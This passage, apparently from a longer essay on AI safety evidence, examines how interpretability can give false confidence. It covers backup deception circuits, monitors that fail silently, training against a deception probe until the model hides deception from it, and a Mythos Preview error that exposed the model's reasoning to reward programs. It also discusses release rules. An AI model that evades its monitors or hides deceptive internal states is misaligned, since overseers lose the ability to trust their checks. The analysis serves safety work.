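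Barez and colleagues consider false confidence the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In one of their examples, developers report that they have removed the circuit for deception, but a backup has taken over. Other failures may also go unnoticed, because a steering vector that no longer works doesn't produce an error message, and a monitor that misses a dangerous activation looks the same as one with nothing to detect.

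Fluent explanations make this worse. Dykstra warns that plausible explanations can substitute for evidence, because AI systems write about as confidently whether or not they have good grounds. A tool that outputs "safety evaluation" in plain English will probably seem more convincing than a probe score of 0.7, even if the tool is wrong more often than the probe.

Internal evidence can also lose its value when developers use it in training. If they keep training a model until a deception probe stops responding, the model may have become honest, or it may have come to represent deception in a way the probe misses. Anthropic tries to avoid this by not training directly against its monitors or audits. When an audit reveals a problem, developers build a separate test to guide the repair and use different data for the training. Developers can still break such rules by accident. During the training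 of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the programs that assign rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of episodes. Anthropic also uses that reasoning as evidence, and it doesn't know how much the error affected it.

When a search finds no fault, that result should count in favour of release only as much as the search's measured detection rate supports. A more cautious rule would let internal evidence count against a release but never in favour of it. That would prevent the mistake with the 5% limit, and it suits a search that is better at finding faults than at showing that a model is sound. But it would also ignore a search that really did catch 90% of faults, and developers would have less reason to build one. If nobody has measured the detection rate, the company can set d to zero, so that finding nothing leaves the probability of a fault at 10%, and see whether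 it would still release the model.
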